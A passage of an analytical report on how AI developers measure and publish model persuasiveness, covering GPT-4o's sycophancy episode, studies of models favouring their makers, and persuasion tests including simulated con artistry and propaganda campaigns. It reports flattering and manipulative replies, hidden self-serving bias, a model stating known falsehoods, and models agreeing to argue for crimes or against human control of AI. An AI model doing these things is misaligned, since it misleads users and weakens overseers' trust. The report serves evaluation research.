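These experiments show what a company could gain by asking a model to persuade. Pursuing users' approval can also change a model's influence without anyone asking for it, as a 2025 update to ChatGPT showed. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

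The cause was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal could reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

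Before release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests on the new version, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who had the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

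OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It chose to launch "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and much shorter account.

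OpenAI does not mention revenue, and it could reasonably have trusted the reactions of many users over a vague unease among a few testers, so it would be unfair to say it chose money over safety. The deeper fault was that OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then tested it partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well. When users' approval conflicted with a warning that nobody could quantify, OpenAI went with the approval. Approval is also a commercial measure in a broad sense, because people keep using and paying for products they like.

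The episode is much weaker evidence about persuasion tests. OpenAI did not overrule or hide a persuasion result, and its account mentions no test of whether the update changed people's beliefs. The standard persuasion experiment might well have missed the problem, because researchers ask the model to argue for a position, while a sycophantic model goes along with the position the user already holds.

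The episode also lends some support to monitoring after release, because OpenAI noticed the fault within days. But users could spot this fault much more easily than a subtle change in their own opinions.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Its frankness also earned it praise. The software developer Simon Willison had called its first account "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) was "delighted" with the second and compared it to a good engineering report on a system failure.

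### Models that favour their makers

A model can also serve its developer's interests by speaking well of the developer. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies. They asked about each story in various ways, such as whether it was accurate or what it implied about the company. Other language models then graded how favourable the answers were, without being told which model had written them.

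Some models are kinder than others about everything, and some scandals are worse than others. The researchers allowed for both with a statistical model whose logic is roughly this:

partiality = (how much kinder a company's models are than other models about its own scandals) − (how much kinder they are about everyone else's)

A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that a company's models always defended it completely and always condemned its rivals. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

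The scores are small, and nobody would notice the bias in a single conversation. The study doesn't show what caused it. A company might have trained its models to protect it, or the bias might have arisen by accident, for instance through training on text written by employees. The models might also have developed the bias independently of what their developers trained them to do. For all four companies, the newest model was the least biased, which could be due to better training or a greater ability to recognise a test.

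Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for the same kind of bias in advice. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that its estimate was biased. GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. Many of the effects were small, and the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models first, so they warn against using the results to rank companies.

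In one experiment, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different ones. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to answers labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets. Developers also use language models as graders in persuasion evaluations, as Google DeepMind did when it counted manipulative tactics in Gemini's conversations. A developer that uses its own model as the grader could therefore get a flattering result without any employee intending it.

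Hiding the names would probably remove much of this bias. Finke and Casper did not tell their graders whose answers they were reading, and found no sign that the graders favoured their own makers. Betley and colleagues also tried asking for fair ratings, which worked for Anthropic's agent but not for OpenAI's.

### When a developer would understate or overstate

Developers also have commercial reasons to find and report unwanted influence. A business that uses a model to check contracts or code needs to know about problems, and will lose money if the model just tells it what it wants to hear. Anthropic earns its revenue from business contracts and subscriptions, so it should be under strong pressure to prevent this. But other business customers, such as shops and travel sites, may want a model that persuades people to buy.

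The law penalises some kinds of influence. Wu and colleagues note that hiding a sponsorship could break American rules on deceptive advertising. They also cite Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its customer service chatbot had invented. Because the airline paid, the pressure on the model's supplier is indirect. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage testing, because test records showing that a company knew about a danger may help the people suing it.

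Reputation matters too, and many people dislike the idea of ads in a chatbot's answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a small survey of 48 people in which 65% called them unacceptable and 4% acceptable. Yet few of the book shoppers noticed that the chatbot was steering them. When the researchers told them about the steering, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its clearly labelled ads had not affected its measures of users' trust.

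These incentives can push a developer's results in different directions. A company is likely to overstate persuasive power to potential customers, much as a drug company gains from showing that its drug has a large effect. OpenAI has a reason to do this now, because evidence that ChatGPT ads change what people buy would be very valuable to the company. Advertising agencies were complaining that they saw no results from the ads shortly before OpenAI announced $1 billion in advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). An impressive result can also help a developer persuade investors that its models are ahead of the competition.

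Developers are more likely to understate a model's persuasiveness when a high score would cost them money by requiring new safeguards, delaying a release or drawing regulators' attention. Companies like Anthropic that sell their products as trustworthy are also more likely to do so. The incentive to understate is weak when a model is far below any threshold and grows as the model approaches one.

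A company can face both pressures at once, and the balance can shift. OpenAI now has less reason to understate how persuasive its models are, because its own framework no longer attaches any consequence to a high persuasion score. Its growing advertising business gives it more reason to measure how well ChatGPT sells products, but no reason to publish what it learns about how ChatGPT changes people's minds on other subjects.

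## What developers choose to measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published persuasion tests, but each measured something different. Anthropic tested whether written arguments changed readers' opinions. OpenAI mostly tested whether its models could impress human raters or trick another language model. Google DeepMind tested whether conversations changed what people believed and what they did with small sums of money. In 2026, researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test than any of these, in which models competed against expert humans. A developer can make a model look more or less persuasive through design choices like these, without altering any data.

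### Written arguments and simulated victims

Anthropic's April 2024 study used 56 claims about subjects such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. The company chose subjects on which few people had firm opinions because it expected arguments to have more effect there. Three people wrote an argument for each claim, and the most persuasive writer earned a bonus. Three people read each argument. Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class.

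As a control, some participants read arguments against undeniable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and hardly changed their answers. This control is weak because people are certain of such facts, while someone who has never thought about the ethics of space exploration might give a different answer the second time for no particular reason. The comparison between Claude and the human writers should still be valid, since this drift would affect both scores alike. But the study can't show how much of the shift the arguments caused.

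Anthropic also tried replacing the readers with language models, but the models' scores did not match people's well. It suspected that the models were biased toward their own arguments, or toward agreeing with whatever text they were given.

For its ChangeMyView test, OpenAI took posts and human replies from the Reddit forum of that name, had its models write their own replies, and asked people to grade each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The score is the chance that a random reply from the model gets a higher grade than a random human one. In OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), GPT-4o and three models in the o1 series all scored about 80% to 90%.

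The five-point scale may have obscured differences among the highest-rated replies. If one human reply in ten earned a 5, a model that earned a 5 every time would beat only 90% of human replies outright. OpenAI reserved "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95%. Averaging several people's grades for each reply would reduce this problem.

OpenAI's other two main tests involved no people. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100. In MakeMeSay, the model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without GPT-4o working out what the word is. The released version of o1 got a payment in 27% of MakeMePay conversations, but only 4% of the money.

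Which of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 or the research agent deep research, is the better manipulator depends on whether the tester counts payments or dollars. In February 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* reported that GPT-4.5 scored highest at obtaining payments, with 57%, and at MakeMeSay, with 72%. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* reports that deep research obtained payments only 36% of the time. But it took 21% of the money, more than GPT-4.5, which often asked for just $2 or $3.

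Simulations like these are fast and cheap, and they harm nobody. They suit tests of propensity, where nobody has to be convinced. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), for example, used a language model as the target when it tested whether models would attempt persuasion on harmful topics. But MakeMePay and MakeMeSay count successes, and a trick that works on GPT-4o may not work on a person. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested GPT-4.5 on people in 2025, it moved their views 10.5 points more than a control, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's high ranking in the simulations may therefore have been correct, but the simulations could not have measured how far either model moves people's views.

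The GPT-4.5 card contains no persuasion test with human participants, although OpenAI still reported ChangeMyView results for deep research in the same month. In both cards, OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because real influence also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it and repeat it over time, which was a fair criticism of its own tests. Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework.

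### Google DeepMind's test on 10,101 people

Google DeepMind's study, published in March 2026, was far more ambitious. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. Participants exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro or read the flip cards, and then had chances to act on their opinions:

- **Policy:** They could sign a petition, and donate some of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group.
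- **Finance:** They divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and stake a real bonus of up to $1 on their chosen split.
- **Health:** They compared two food supplements. They could then ask to see a health adviser, and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned at the end. The table compares Gemini's effect with that of the flip cards.

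| Subject | Beliefs | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Larger | Larger | No difference found |
| Finance | Larger | No difference found | Larger |
| Health | Mixed | No difference found | No difference found |

Gemini was most effective in finance, which a company that tested only policy would have missed. Asking only about beliefs would not have shown that people who changed their minds about a policy were signing petitions but not giving noticeably more money. Results also differed by country. Participants in India strengthened their existing beliefs less than those in Britain and the United States on policy and health, but were more willing to act.

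The main finding, that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not reliably predict how much it influences people, has exceptions. When told to use manipulative tactics, Gemini strengthened more people's beliefs about the funds and reversed more people's preferences between supplements. Two tactics, turning people against a group and making them doubt their surroundings, were correlated with more belief change but may not have caused it.

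Google DeepMind's test is the best of the three companies' tests. It used real people, measured actions as well as beliefs, and included results that were not simply reassuring. Google also drew on it for its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Its main gap is that it had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether Gemini is more persuasive than a person. In Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company plans to study audio, video and AI agents next.

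### Expert persuaders and real donations

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, publicly recording the design and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose the most convenient analysis afterwards.

The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and gave the debaters time and incentives to prepare. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the ten policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. After losing to the AI, 43 debaters returned for coaching. They used a tool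 that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A text chat without this limit favours the AI, and people might do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them. The limit would make little sense in a safety test, though, because chatbots in real use don't have it.

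The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups in the study that made more claims persuaded more, and the accuracy of the claims seemed to matter little. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims from 78% under other instructions to 62%.

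These results show a weakness in Google DeepMind's propensity measure. It covers eight tactics, including false promises and false urgency, but not ordinary factual errors. A model that confidently made many factual errors could change many minds and still score well for avoiding manipulation.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered everyone another £1 and detected no effect from either. Unlike the original experiments, this follow-up was not preregistered.

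### Which way each choice pushes the result

Most of the choices that raise or lower a persuasion score also have an innocent explanation.

| Choice | Effect on the model's apparent persuasiveness | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| One message instead of a conversation | Lowers it | Cheaper, and every reader sees the same text |
| Laypeople instead of experts as the baseline | Raises it | Experts are expensive and hard to recruit |
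| An earlier version instead of the final one | Either way | Tests with people take time |
| Plain instructions and no further training | Lowers it | Closer to ordinary use, and avoids building a dangerous model |
| Refusals left on | Lowers it | Matches what the public will use |
| One session instead of many | Probably lowers it | Long studies are expensive and could harm people |
| A rating straight after the chat | Raises it | Follow-ups take months |
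| Topics without firm opinions | Raises it | Effects are easier to detect |
| Beliefs instead of behaviour | Either way | Questions are cheap, and costly actions could hurt participants |

Some of these reasons are more convincing than others, and they don't apply equally to every tester.

Testing single messages is reasonable for social media posts but poor for chatbots, because a conversation can be more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), which reported an experiment with 25,982 Americans, found diminishing gains in the persuasiveness of single messages as models grew larger. Anyone relying on such tests might have concluded that the danger was levelling off. Anthropic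 acknowledged in 2024 that a dialogue-based test might find a larger effect and said it was working on one.

**Model version.** OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports that the company ran both of its human persuasion tests on a nearly finished version of the model, and judged the results still valid because the later changes were small. That may be true, but nominally small changes can have large effects on persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, about three more than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. The update that later made GPT-4o sycophantic also changed its training, not its size.

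Limited time is a good reason for developers to start testing on an early version of a model, but a weaker one for skipping a smaller repeat test on the final version, especially when the last round of training was meant to make the model more pleasant to talk to.

**Instructions and further training.** Outsiders can try different instructions, but they usually can't retrain a commercial model. Instead of retraining the companies' models, Hackenburg and colleagues picked the most promising of several replies from them, which added only 0.6 points on average. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training in their experiments would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. It would move people who had disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. A developer could probably make its own model more persuasive still, so it is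 in the best position to find the upper limit.

Developers have a serious ethical reason to be cautious about training a model to be as persuasive as possible, because it would be dangerous if it leaked. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't release most of its transcripts, partly because others could use them to train such a model. Developers have less of an excuse for not testing their existing models with different instructions, which costs almost nothing and creates no new model.

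OpenAI asked people to choose between political messages by o1 and GPT-4o. The released version of o1 refused to write any, so OpenAI used a version without safety training, which won 47.1% of the comparisons. This was the right way to measure ability, because counting refusals as failures would have made o1 appear harmless, even though anyone who got past the refusals would have had a model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

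In MakeMePay, o1 obtained payments slightly more often with its safety training than without it, so refusals don't lower every score. Testing both versions is best, since results with safety training describe ordinary use and results without it describe the danger if safeguards fail. A company that already has both versions can't easily cite cost as a reason to test only one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles requests to help commit fraud more safely than its predecessor. That result doesn't show how many people would fall for a fraud if the model did help.

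A rating taken immediately after one chat overstates the chat's lasting effect. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and even less remained in the longer follow-up to the 2026 experiments. But people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and nobody knows whether the effects add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list among the main questions for future research.

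A developer that wants to release a model next month can't wait ten months for an answer. But it could release the model and contact the participants again later, which would help it understand the next model.

Anthropic's choice of unfamiliar subjects probably raised the scores of both Claude and the human writers. The AI's lead over humans also depends on the subject and on who takes part. In the 2026 study, the lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten issues. It was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started out fairly supportive, perhaps because supporters had less room to become more supportive. A tester who picked popular policies would find a smaller lead.

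Ethics limits which topics developers can test more than cost does. It would be wrong, for example, to test whether a model can talk patients out of taking their medicine. According to King, Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more vulnerable.

Developers that want to know whether a model can change behaviour have to measure behaviour directly. The results don't support the assumption that actions are harder to change than opinions, which would make a belief score a safe upper limit. Gemini changed beliefs about policy without a detectable effect on donations, but in finance it changed both beliefs and investments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and actions were unrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at producing political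 action. For their charity experiment, they instead told the AI to explain what each donation would achieve.

### How a small study produces a tie

The number of participants is a design choice too, and it affects the result in a predictable way. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For a comparison between two equal groups, the number of people they need is roughly:

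people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (gap)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual standard for statistical significance, which allows a 5% risk of finding a gap where none exists. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Suppose that people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. To detect a 2-point gap between an AI and human persuaders, a study needs:

2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4 = 2,450 people per group

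A 5-point gap takes only about 390. Because the formula squares the gap, halving it quadruples the number of people required.

The next table shows how often, under the same assumptions, a study would miss a real gap and report "no significant difference from humans".

| People per group | True gap of 2 points | True gap of 3 points | True gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 84% | 69% | 31% |
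| 1,000 | 57% | 23% | Under 1% |
| 2,450 | 20% | 1% | Under 1% |

With 300 people per group, a model that is truly 3 points more persuasive than humans would appear to tie with them about two times in three. Adjusting for people's first ratings reduces the spread, so a study needs fewer people, but one that is too small can still miss a real difference.

A statistical tie can also make a model look more persuasive than it is. Judging by its design, Anthropic's study collected about 500 ratings of human-written arguments, and these arguments scored slightly higher than those by Claude 3 Opus. A larger study might have found that the model was less persuasive than the human writers.

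The 2026 study contains a more convincing tie, between the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6, which rules out a large gap in either direction. The effect of the coaching was less certain. Debaters improved by 1.0 point, with a range from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching could have done nothing or helped quite a bit.

Cost is a better explanation for small studies by academics than for small studies by developers. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. If a session lasts 20 minutes, 600 participants cost £2,400 and 4,900 cost £19,600. Paying human canvassers £140 an hour for 2,450 conversations of 14 minutes would add about £80,000. These sums leave out staff, fees and time spent waiting for a partner, but they are small for a company with billions in revenue.

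Difficulty recruiting participants is a better excuse for a small sample than lack of money. Even in the 2026 study, the target was only about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders, the most that its budget, timetable and pool of participants allowed. A developer in a hurry could reasonably end up with fewer. But it could still publish the margin of error and say how large an advantage the study might have missed, at no extra expense.

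### What the tests leave out

None of the developers' tests described above measured how well a model sells its developer's or an advertiser's products, how dependent people become on it over months, or whether it influences people in its developer's favour. Developers may run such tests without publishing them.

Google DeepMind's health experiment came closest to measuring sales, because participants could give up real money for a supplement. But the supplements were imaginary, and Google had nothing to gain from either one. In MakeMePay, both the money and the customer were imaginary. The best measurement of selling is still the book experiment that Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran independently of the companies whose models they tested.

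Dependence is difficult to study because it takes months, and an experiment that tried to make people rely emotionally on a chatbot would be hard to justify. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship, romance and mental health among the areas they did not cover. But a developer could measure dependence without creating it, by asking a sample of volunteers who already use its chatbot every day about their habits and opinions at regular intervals. This would give an early warning, though it would not prove that the chatbot caused any change, since heavy users may differ from others to begin with. OpenAI noted in February 2025 that the real influence operations it had detected often involved "repeated exposure or emotional reliance".

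Developers have little excuse, on grounds of cost or ethics, for not testing whether their models influence people in the developer's favour. Researchers could ask people for their views on a proposed AI law, let them discuss it with one of several companies' models, and then ask again. If one company's model consistently moved people towards that company's position, and rival models didn't, the difference would be hard to explain away. The experiment would need no more people than an ordinary policy test and would put them at no greater risk.

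Google DeepMind may have an innocent reason for not testing whether its models favour the company. It designed its tests around misuse, and a team focused on misuse by outsiders would not naturally think of such a test. But a developer would also have the most reason to dislike the result of this test.

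## What developers publish and what they leave out

Developers have changed their persuasion tests over time, and they publish results for some models but not others. So readers have little evidence of whether one company's models are becoming more persuasive, or how they compare with a rival's.

### The record by model

| Model | Date | Published persuasion or manipulation result |
|---|---|---|
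| Claude 3 Opus | April 2024 | Numbers, from human readers |
| o1 | 2024 | Numbers, from human raters and simulations |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Numbers, and a rating of "medium" |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Numbers, from simulations only |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No safety report at release |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | A verdict, and a chart of effects on people |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | No verdict under OpenAI's safety framework |
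| Claude Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | June and July 2026 | Numbers, from simulations |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Numbers from simulations, and a verdict of "inconclusive" |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None among OpenAI's main safety findings |

The table does not cover Meta, xAI or the latest models from the other three companies, such as Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These omissions are not evidence of what the companies did or did not publish.

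Numerical results are more useful than a finding of "below the threshold" because readers can compare them with the next model's results or apply a stricter threshold than the company did. From the finding alone, readers can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

OpenAI's recent silence on persuasion follows from its policy. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave verdicts on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, which are the subjects its framework still tracks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important points about the safety of GPT-6 Astra, and none concerns the model's influence on users' opinions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related test of whether the model follows the company's standards on emotional reliance when talking to teenagers. Astra did better than its predecessor, but the test scores the model's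 replies in difficult conversations, so it can't show whether teenagers become attached to the model.

OpenAI may have other results. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company has a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it aligned with the EU's Code of Practice and which lists harmful manipulation as a risk. OpenAI therefore presumably assesses this risk in some form, but an assessment made for a regulator need not appear in a system card.

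### Deep research and the late reports of 2025

A report can also arrive too late to help the first users. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, for Pro subscribers and promised a system card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary from that period, complains that the public knew little more than that the underlying model had received a "medium" rating and passed OpenAI's internal review.

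OpenAI's system card for deep research, published on 25 February 2025, rated the model "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating at which OpenAI then allowed a release. The model's written arguments did about as well as those of earlier models in the ChangeMyView test. In another test, it tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word 24% of the time, compared with 62% for the smaller o3-mini.

OpenAI explained the rating partly by the product's limits. Deep research was slow and expensive, and users could run it only a few times, so anyone planning mass persuasion would probably choose something cheaper and less wordy. This reasoning is sensible for mass persuasion, but a fraudster targeting one rich person might accept the delay. It also depends on how OpenAI sold the model, which OpenAI could change at any time.

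OpenAI at first released deep research in ChatGPT but not through the API, the interface that lets other businesses build products on a model. It wrote in the card that it was reconsidering how to test persuasion, but the card's discussion of persuasion does not give this as the reason for keeping the model out of the API, or mention the API. The card is therefore poor evidence that a persuasion result ever held back a product.

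OpenAI later opened two versions of deep research to developers, including one that ran on the smaller o4-mini model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reported. The release would have been a good time for OpenAI to revisit an argument about cost, speed and limits on use, but by then it had dropped persuasion from its framework and no longer required itself to do so.

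Other reports were late or missing. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model at the frontier. Goldman and Kahn note that other companies had published reports months after release or not at all. They quote Miranda Bogen, who objected that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. The record for 2026 is better in this respect. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model, then corrected and extended the card several times in the following weeks.

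### Anthropic's inconclusive result

Anthropic's 2026 test measures how well a model can run a propaganda campaign, rather than how well it can win an argument. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, traces it to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model receives tools for opening accounts, posting and tracking an audience on simulated social media platforms, and has to run a campaign lasting several simulated weeks. In one scenario, it tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other, it looks for divisions between groups and inflames them. The simulated platforms ban accounts and limit posting, as real ones do, which tests whether the model can adapt.

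Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives scores for four models. Anthropic tested versions that had been trained less to refuse harmful requests. It ran each scenario eight times at the hardest level and reported the median score out of 32.

| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
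| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

In July 2026, Anthropic judged Opus 5 well short of being able to run such an operation by itself. Two months later, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. Scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate models near the threshold. The threshold also depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep the beliefs it gives them, but the test used Claude to simulate the targets.

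The second reason is a good one. Anthropic had found in 2024 that language models' ratings of arguments did not match people's well. The targets were just as artificial when a model scored low, but the company can fairly treat low and high scores differently. A model that can't keep its fake accounts running can't run a campaign against anyone, while one that can may still fail to convince people. The test could therefore show that a model was below the threshold, but never that it had reached it.

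An experiment with people could help settle the question. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test but released Fable 5.1 without one. It notes that the fully trained versions of its models refused both tasks.

Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing the scores and putting the inconclusive verdict in the card's opening summary. It also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to state things it knew were false, if the harm seemed low. This matters for sales as well as politics, because a business that builds a product on Claude can write such instructions.

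Reports of real misuse are another form of disclosure. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence campaigns and scams. All but one involved models weaker than the Fable and Mythos series, and the period ended before Anthropic released Fable 5.1, so these cases can't show whether the highest-scoring model would succeed against real people.

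### Two tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to Google's safety framework in September 2025. A representative told Axios that the company had built new tests for it, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google published results for Gemini 3 Pro in November, and researchers at FAR.AI tested the same model a few months later. Their results appear to contradict Google's.

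Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study with 610 people, which had the same basic design as the much larger one that Google DeepMind published the following March. Gemini was told to persuade people and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. On most measures, it changed their beliefs and behaviour more than written cards did. Google found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and said that neither came near the level that would trigger an internal alert. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold for influence strong enough to contribute to severe harm.

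Google also measured how often its models used manipulative tactics (their propensity), with a chatbot playing a user who had a decision to make. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told only to help the user decide. Google wrote that it "did not see evidence that this increase translates into greater manipulative efficacy". It did not say how large the increase was, and it left the increase out of the table summarising the report's main results.

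FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval, described in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measures only propensity, or how readily a model tries to persuade. One model tries to convince a second, which plays a person who starts out rejecting a claim. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade, and human annotators largely agreed with its judgments. The 600 claims range from harmless opinions to support for terrorism. The researchers count attempts because a message that fails with one person may work on another, and because testing whether people can be talked into joining a terrorist group would be unethical.

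The test exposed a weakness in the models' training. Leading models almost always refuse to help a user commit a serious crime, but many agreed when the researchers asked them to persuade someone else to commit one.

In February 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the most harmful claims, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had fallen to almost zero. Gemini 3 Pro's rate depended heavily on the test's settings. It dropped to about 25% when the researchers set the model to reason at greater length, and to 75% when they removed two sentences, one describing the task as research and the other urging the model to try as hard as it could. "Complies with almost any request" is therefore accurate for only some settings, although even 25% is far above the rivals'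 rates. However, both rivals refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI.

Google's verdict and FAR.AI's finding can both be true, because Google's verdict rested on efficacy and FAR.AI measured propensity.

Google relied mainly on efficacy because its threshold concerns misuse, in which someone deliberately asks the model to manipulate people. Efficacy is a reasonable measure of how dangerous that ability is, but the model's willingness also matters, because a refusal is one of the few things that can stop such a user.

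The report might have reassured readers on this point too. Google had engaged outside testers, whom it did not name, to try about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. They found that overtly harmful responses were rare, but they tested an earlier version of the model and classified the answers with their own software, so their result isn't directly comparable with FAR.AI's.

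A low average can also hide a high rate for one kind of request. Suppose that 1% of the prompts, or 750, asked the model to persuade someone of something extreme, and that it complied with 90% of those. The resulting 675 harmful answers would add only 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate.

FAR.AI's researchers also dispute how Google interpreted its own efficacy results. They point out that the odds of a participant changing sides were more than twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were so wide that the difference was not statistically significant. They think it most likely that the newer model was more persuasive and that Google had too few participants to show it.

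To see how this can happen, suppose 200 people talk to each model, and 10 change sides after talking to the old one and 19 after talking to the new one.

odds ratio = (19 ÷ 181) ÷ (10 ÷ 190) ≈ 2.0

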